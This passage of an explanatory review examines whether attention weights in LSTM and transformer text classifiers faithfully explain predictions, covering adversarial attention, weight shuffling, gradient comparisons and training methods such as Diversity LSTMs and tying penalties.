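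The adversarial weights in the frozen-weights test came from models with a λ of 0.001. On IMDB, the adversarial model had an F1 score of 0.905 and a divergence of 0.615, so it was as accurate as the ordinary model with almost entirely different attention weights. The small network scored only 0.700 with those weights, when answering "positive" to every review would score about 0.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary attention captures something about the words that adversarial attention does not. The result also means that an accurate LSTM can attend to positions whose words, taken alone, are of little use for predicting the answer, so a model's accuracy does not guarantee that its heat-map highlights the right words.

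On the Anemia task, however, the adversarial weights were as useful as the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, which contain many positive examples with a few telling words. The adversarial weights also stayed closer to the ordinary ones on this task than on the others.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Much of the dispute depends on what people expect from an explanation. Jain and Wallace argue that a second heat-map that gives the same prediction undermines the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

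Their reply works well when a text contains more than one sufficient reason. If a review includes both "terrible" and "awful", a model could attend to either word and correctly classify the review as negative. Each heat-map would show one real reason and omit the other. Jain and Wallace concede that someone might accept one sufficient reason as an explanation, though they would prefer a model to highlight all the plausible reasons.

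The reply is less convincing for "waste" and "was". Highlighting "waste" suggests that the prediction was negative because the model attended to that word. If attending to "was" gives the same output, that explanation is doubtful. The original weights still correctly show how the model averaged its hidden states, but a user can't rely on them to learn what the prediction depended on.

The two papers are closer on this question than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that an explanation need not be unique if it only has to be plausible, but they accept uniqueness as a well-defined requirement for a stricter kind of understanding, in which the weights show how the model links inputs to outputs. They also write that their own adversarial results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the attention weights cautious. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in a revised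 version that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer.

### Changing the weights without retraining the model

The teams also disagree about whether changing the attention weights in a trained model can teach us anything. Bibal and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Ju and colleagues side with Wiegreffe and Pinter, arguing that the manipulation is meaningless because a network with altered weights no longer counts as a trained model.

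Shuffling the attention weights shows how much one output depends on their arrangement, given the hidden states the model computed. If the output barely changes, the arrangement did not matter much for that text. Shuffling does put the trained network into a state that training never produced, but so does ablation, which is still a standard way to find out what a part of the network does.

Shuffling can't show whether a trained model would ever use the other weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that testing this requires retraining. But the retrained adversarial LSTM is a different model with different hidden states, so its heat-map might be faithful to its own predictions and reveal nothing about the original. Explaining one decision by an existing model requires evidence from that model, so the tests by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith are more relevant for this purpose.

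Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. This counts against reading a heat-map of the weights as a list of causes, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from changing the weights alone.

### Are gradients a fair standard?

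Jain and Wallace claimed only that people who rely on attention should worry if it agrees poorly with both gradients and leave-one-out scores. They admitted that nobody can say how high the correlation should be. Later papers posed the main challenge to this standard.

*Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other attribution methods on two kinds of network. One of these, LIME, hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In most cases, none of the methods agreed with one another, so the paper concludes that rank correlation between methods does not measure the quality of an explanation. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) makes the same argument and reports particularly low agreement for a transformer. It argues that attention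 should not have to agree with the established methods when they do not agree among themselves.

How well attention does as an explanation can then depend on which method is the standard. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) studied a model that summarises news articles. Attention had a rank correlation of 0.64 with DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, but only 0.1 with LIME. LIME's correlation with a third method, Gradient SHAP, was 0.15. No explanation can agree closely with two standards that agree so little on a text. If their correlation is 0.15, no ranking can have a correlation above about 0.76 with both.

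This makes the correlations considerably weaker evidence against attention, but they are still evidence. In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. A leave-one-out score also records the effect of actually removing a word from the text, although duplicate words can distort it. A low correlation between attention and these scores means that the words with the most attention were often not the ones whose removal changed the output most.

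Jain and Wallace suggested that the methods might agree better if researchers compared only the top few words. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* cites other research that still found widespread disagreement, whether the number of top words was fixed or depended on the length of the text.

Serrano and Smith compared attention with a competing ranking based on gradients, and judged both by how many items had to be removed before the decision changed. Their finding that attention often misses a smaller set of items whose removal would change the decision would therefore stand even if gradients were a poor explanation, but it assumes that zeroing and rescaling the weights is a fair test. Bibal and colleagues consider how to evaluate faithfulness still an open question, because the usual comparison methods can mislead and human judgement measures only plausibility.

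### Differences between tasks

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that process a single text, where attention may be least informative. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues argued in 2019 that attention in such a classifier works much like a gate. Changing the learned weights significantly reduced performance in tasks that involve a second text, such as translation and inference.

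Two other observations support this conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that randomly shuffling the attention weights considerably affected Jain and Wallace's model for questions about CNN articles. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and inference, but could not produce models with different attention weights. This failure does not prove that no such models exist, but it suggests that they are harder to find for these tasks.

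Even when a search finds different weights for a question, they may be weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than they seem. One of Jain and Wallace's examples contains the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden", and asks where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the adversarial weights in such examples select another occurrence of the correct word. Attending to "garden" in John's sentence gives the right answer, even though that sentence is not about Sandra.

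However, attention does not meet both of Jain and Wallace's requirements on these tasks. For the CNN questions, changing the weights affects the predictions, but the correlation with gradients is only 0.20, about half that for film reviews. A prediction can depend heavily on the weights even when they rank the words poorly, because each weight applies to a hidden state rather than directly to a word.

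According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side of the debate over attention as explanation yet had definitive theoretical support. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, advise researchers to test attention on their own model and dataset, because results vary too much for one general answer.

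## Why do attention weights and importance come apart, and can training bring them together?

Treating an attention weight as a word's importance assumes that the hidden state at each position represents the word there, that the hidden states differ enough for their weights in the average to matter, and that a state's effect on the output grows with its weight. Each of these assumptions can fail in an ordinary LSTM classifier.

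### Information from other words

In a simplified recurrent network, each hidden state could be half the previous state plus a number for the current word. If these numbers are −2, 0 and 0 for the phrase "waste of time", only "waste" expresses an opinion, and the hidden states are −2, −1 and −0.5. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the context vector is −0.7.

A heat-map of these weights would highlight "time", even though replacing "time" with another neutral word would change nothing. Replacing "waste" with a neutral word would bring the context vector to 0. The weight of 0.8 is the share of the average that comes from the hidden state at "time", but most of that state's content came from "waste", two words earlier.

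Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that a classifier is trained only to predict the correct label, so a hidden state can lose much of the information about its own word. They estimated the mutual information between words' embeddings and the hidden states at the same positions, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For frequent words in SST, it was 2.3 in an ordinary LSTM and 5.1 in a version that added each embedding to its hidden state.

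Mixing may also explain why attention often falls on punctuation. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues found that an LSTM gave punctuation 28.6% of its attention on Yelp reviews, where punctuation made up only 11.0% of the tokens. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 34.0% and 10.5%. They suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole context instead of representing single words.

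### Hidden states that resemble one another

Suppose a review has three hidden states, 2.0, 2.1 and −1, and a sigmoid turns their weighted average into the probability of "positive".

| Attention weights | Weighted average | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.847 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.78 | 0.856 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.39 | 0.404 |

Moving the large weight from the first word to the second changes the heat-map a lot but barely changes the prediction, because the two words have nearly equal states. Moving it to the third word changes the decision. If most of the states in a text are alike, most rearrangements of the weights will have little effect on the prediction.

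Mohankumar and colleagues measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. It is 1 when all the states point in the same direction. For perpendicular states of equal length, it is 0.71 if there are two and 0.1 if there are 100, so a conicity score is hard to interpret without a baseline for texts of the same length. Across their datasets, ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. The similarity of the LSTMs' hidden states helps explain why shuffling the attention weights had so little effect in many of the 2019 experiments.

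### Large weights with small effects

A large weight also has little effect if the vector it multiplies is small. A weight of 0.7 on a state of 0.1 contributes 0.07 to the average, while a weight of 0.3 on a state of 2 contributes 0.6.

For longer vectors, what counts is the part that the output layer uses. If w is the output layer's list of weights and b its bias, the logit is

Σᵢ αᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

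Each position therefore contributes its attention weight multiplied by the score its hidden state would produce alone. A state can contain large numbers and still have a score near zero if w gives those numbers little weight or their effects cancel out.

Tutek and Šnajder used this formula to calculate what the model would predict if one hidden state received all the attention. In one SST sentence, the states at most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. For correctly classified AG News articles, the average probability from a single state was 0.887. Almost any attention weights would produce a similar prediction in such a model, so the weights reveal little about the decision.

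### Why a second text makes a difference

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared models that process one text with models for inference, question answering and translation. In one test they used equal attention weights throughout training and testing, and in another they shuffled the learned weights of a trained model. The scores are accuracy percentages, except for translation, which uses BLEU.

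| Task | Learned attention | Change with equal weights | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one text | 83.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| IMDB, one text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| SNLI, two sentences | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| CNN, question and article | 63.4 | −30.8 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k, English–German translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

They compare attention in a single-text classifier to a gate because the query is the same for every text. In a task with two texts, such as question answering, the query for one text comes from the other, so the same word can receive a high weight for one question and a low weight for another.

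The design of the SNLI model accounts for much of its large drop in accuracy. Its output layer receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence can affect that average only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three classes would give. The attention weights carry information that this model needs, but the drop does not show that the words with the largest weights are the most important.

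Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention weights in single-text classifiers do not reflect the model's reasoning because they act as a gate. That doesn't follow, because a gate that nearly closed on irrelevant words and opened on relevant ones would be quite informative. The comparison better explains why a classifier can manage without learned attention weights, since the recurrent encoder can do similar filtering itself.

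They also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB film reviews, people said yes in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights. Shuffling only reduced the model's accuracy on these reviews from 91% to 84%. On a question-answering task from bAbI, which uses very short artificial stories, it reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%. The original attention weights for the film reviews were therefore plausible to people, even though the predictions barely depended on them.

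### Training the hidden states to differ

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to make the weights matter by making the hidden states less alike. Their Orthogonal LSTM changes the network itself. After computing a new state ĥ, it removes the part that points in the same direction as the mean m of the earlier states:

h = ĥ − [(ĥ · m) / (m · m)] m

If m is (2, 0) and ĥ is (1.8, 0.6), the result is (0, 0.6), which is ĥ without the part it shares with m.

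Their Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary network and adds a penalty during training:

loss = −p(correct answer) + λ × conicity

λ was 0.5 for most datasets. Conicity on IMDB fell from 0.69 to 0.08, the value for random directions. The table gives accuracy percentages and includes a model with attention but no recurrence for comparison.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No recurrence |
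|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| CNN | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

The Diversity LSTM was less accurate than the ordinary LSTM on 9 of 14 tasks, usually by less than two points, but it lost almost five points on the CNN questions. On SST it did no better than the model without recurrence. Someone who wants interpretable attention for that task could use the simpler model, in which no information passes between words. Recurrence is worth keeping for Yelp and especially for CNN, where the simpler model did much worse.

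In return, the attention weights became more informative by several measures. Like Serrano and Smith, Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention until the decision changed. On several datasets, this took far fewer removals with the new models. Paraphrase detection was an exception, probably because it requires the whole sentence. The researchers also trained a separate model to select a few words from which the classifier could still predict the answer. On SST, these words received 35% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 62% of the Diversity LSTM's. Attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

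The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose on most tasks, for example from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat-maps from the two models and preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 62.2% of SNLI examples, which is evidence of plausibility.

After this training, shuffling the weights changed the output much more. This is partly a direct consequence of the training, because averages of dissimilar vectors are sensitive to the weights. Distinct states also don't necessarily represent their own words. They could be just as distinct if each stored the previous word, which is one possible cause of the German–English alignments that were off by one position.

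### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder addressed mixing more directly. They penalised the distance between each hidden state hₜ and the embedding eₜ of its word, averaged over the T words in a text:

(δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

The number δ sets the strength of this "tying" penalty. Another version of the model had an additional training task, which was to predict masked words from the hidden states at their positions. Each word had a 15% chance of being masked. This should encourage the states to retain information about words, although predicting a masked word also requires information from its neighbours.

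The next table gives F1 scores as percentages. The number in brackets is how many points the score fell when the researchers shuffled the trained model's attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Tying | Hidden-word task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (14.1) | 91.4 (43.2) | 91.5 (66.0) |
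| IMDB | 88.3 (13.4) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

Tying lowered scores by at most 1.2 points here and made the predictions depend much more on the arrangement of the attention weights. It also kept the hidden states of neutral words closer to the point where the model is undecided. On AG News, the average probability from a single state fell from 0.887 without tying to 0.615 with it.

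A simpler version joined each word's embedding to its hidden state. This guaranteed that the word's information was still available, but shuffling the weights on SST lowered the score by only 4.7 points, about the same as in the ordinary LSTM. Keeping the information available is evidently not enough, perhaps because the output layer can use the mixed part of the vector instead of the embedding.

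Tutek and Šnajder count fragility in favour of interpretability, because a fragile model has fewer alternative heat-maps that lead to the same prediction. But a model could be just as fragile if its weights selected states full of information from other words. The increase in mutual information with tying, from 2.3 to 4.9 on SST, is therefore important further evidence. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof and that most of the datasets lack human annotations of the relevant words.

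Their preliminary tests with deeper networks suggest that mixing gets worse as layers are added. In an ordinary LSTM on SST, the loss from shuffling fell from 5.0 points with one layer to 0.7 with three. With tying, it fell only from 18.0 to 13.9 on SST, but from 43.3 to 21.3 on IMDB.

Both remedies produce a new model, so they cannot explain decisions made by a model already in use. Developers can also do the opposite and train models to display misleading attention.

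### Changing attention and measuring the effect

A model that keeps its inputs separate before the attention layer avoids much of the mixing problem. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) describes a non-recurrent model of this kind for forecasting irregular measurements, including those from intensive care. For each variable, such as sodium or heart rate, the model stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent rate of change. It embeds each variable separately, then combines the embeddings with attention, so the weight on sodium applies to sodium's own measurements.

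Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the forecast error again. On one intensive-care dataset, the mean squared error rose by 0.0417 from about 0.0023, making it nearly 20 times as large. Removing the three smallest weights changed the error by about −0.00001.

The first result is good evidence that the forecasts depend on the most attended variables. The second is less informative because removing variables with very small weights barely changes the output, whatever those variables contain. If three weights are 0.001 each, removing them raises the others by only about 0.3%. The researchers also did not compare attention with a ranking based on gradients, which often identified smaller decisive sets in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

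Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead of removing it. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help small transformer language models retain information over the length of a clause. To test this, they added a constant to the attention scores of those tokens before the softmax, in every layer. The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16–24%.

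The models' behaviour mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant benefit, and the larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, though this result came from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.53 at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. Inserting new commas at approximate clause boundaries did improve some models' predictions compared with inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states compute, not because of how much attention they receive.

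This fits the account of information mixing, but Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. Extra attention could also have failed to help because the original weights were already suitable. Removing attention from the same tokens would test more directly whether the models relied on it.

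Their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. In a test of recalling names at a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B scored 84.0% and LLaMA-1B scored 58.5%. Attention had declined more steeply in LLaMA-1B, so its lower score is what one would expect from the decline, but they present the result as contrary to that expectation.

### Attribution methods as an alternative

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should try to make attention a better explanation when attribution methods already exist. They observe that papers on attention as explanation usually want to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. They see no good argument for using attention for this purpose. Attribution methods typically follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention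 weights describe one step in the middle, when each word's representation may already include information from other words.

In the "waste of time" example, with the attention weights held fixed, the gradients of the context vector with respect to the three words' numbers are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying each gradient by its word's number (−2, 0 and 0) correctly gives −0.7 for "waste" and 0 for the others. The gradient alone would rank "time" first, just as attention does. Bastings and Filippova therefore distinguish sensitivity (how much a change in an input would alter the output) from saliency (how much the actual input contributed to the output).

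They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since they could use the gradients instead. Convenience is a weak defence of attention because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They cite a 2019 comparison by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods did better than attention even for word alignment in translation, where attention had first seemed informative.

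The main difficulty with this proposal is choosing the attribution method. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse a particular one. They concede that some methods are unreliable, and that deleting words can change a prediction merely because the shortened text is unlike the training data. Later studies found that the methods often give conflicting results. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention can be useful for other purposes, citing an experiment in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

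In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) argue that a good explanation should use the mechanisms known to be central to a model, which in a transformer include attention. But they accept that the weights do not directly determine the output. Their method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that weight, setting negative gradients to zero. It then divides the total among the words using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group.

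Part of the case against raw attention still stands after this reply, because the method needs gradients to turn the weights into contributions. In a recurrent classifier with one attention layer, multiplying a weight by its gradient gives αᵢ (w · hᵢ), the contribution of one hidden state to the logit, apart from the bias. This corrects for states with little effect on the output, and omitting the step that discards negative gradients also shows which states counted against the prediction. It does not separate the contributions of the words mixed together in each state.

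In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) take a middle position. They regard attention as a partial signal that can suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the model. For example, if a heat-map of "waste of time" highlights "time" but replacing that word leaves the output unchanged, researchers would have a reason to look at the words before it.
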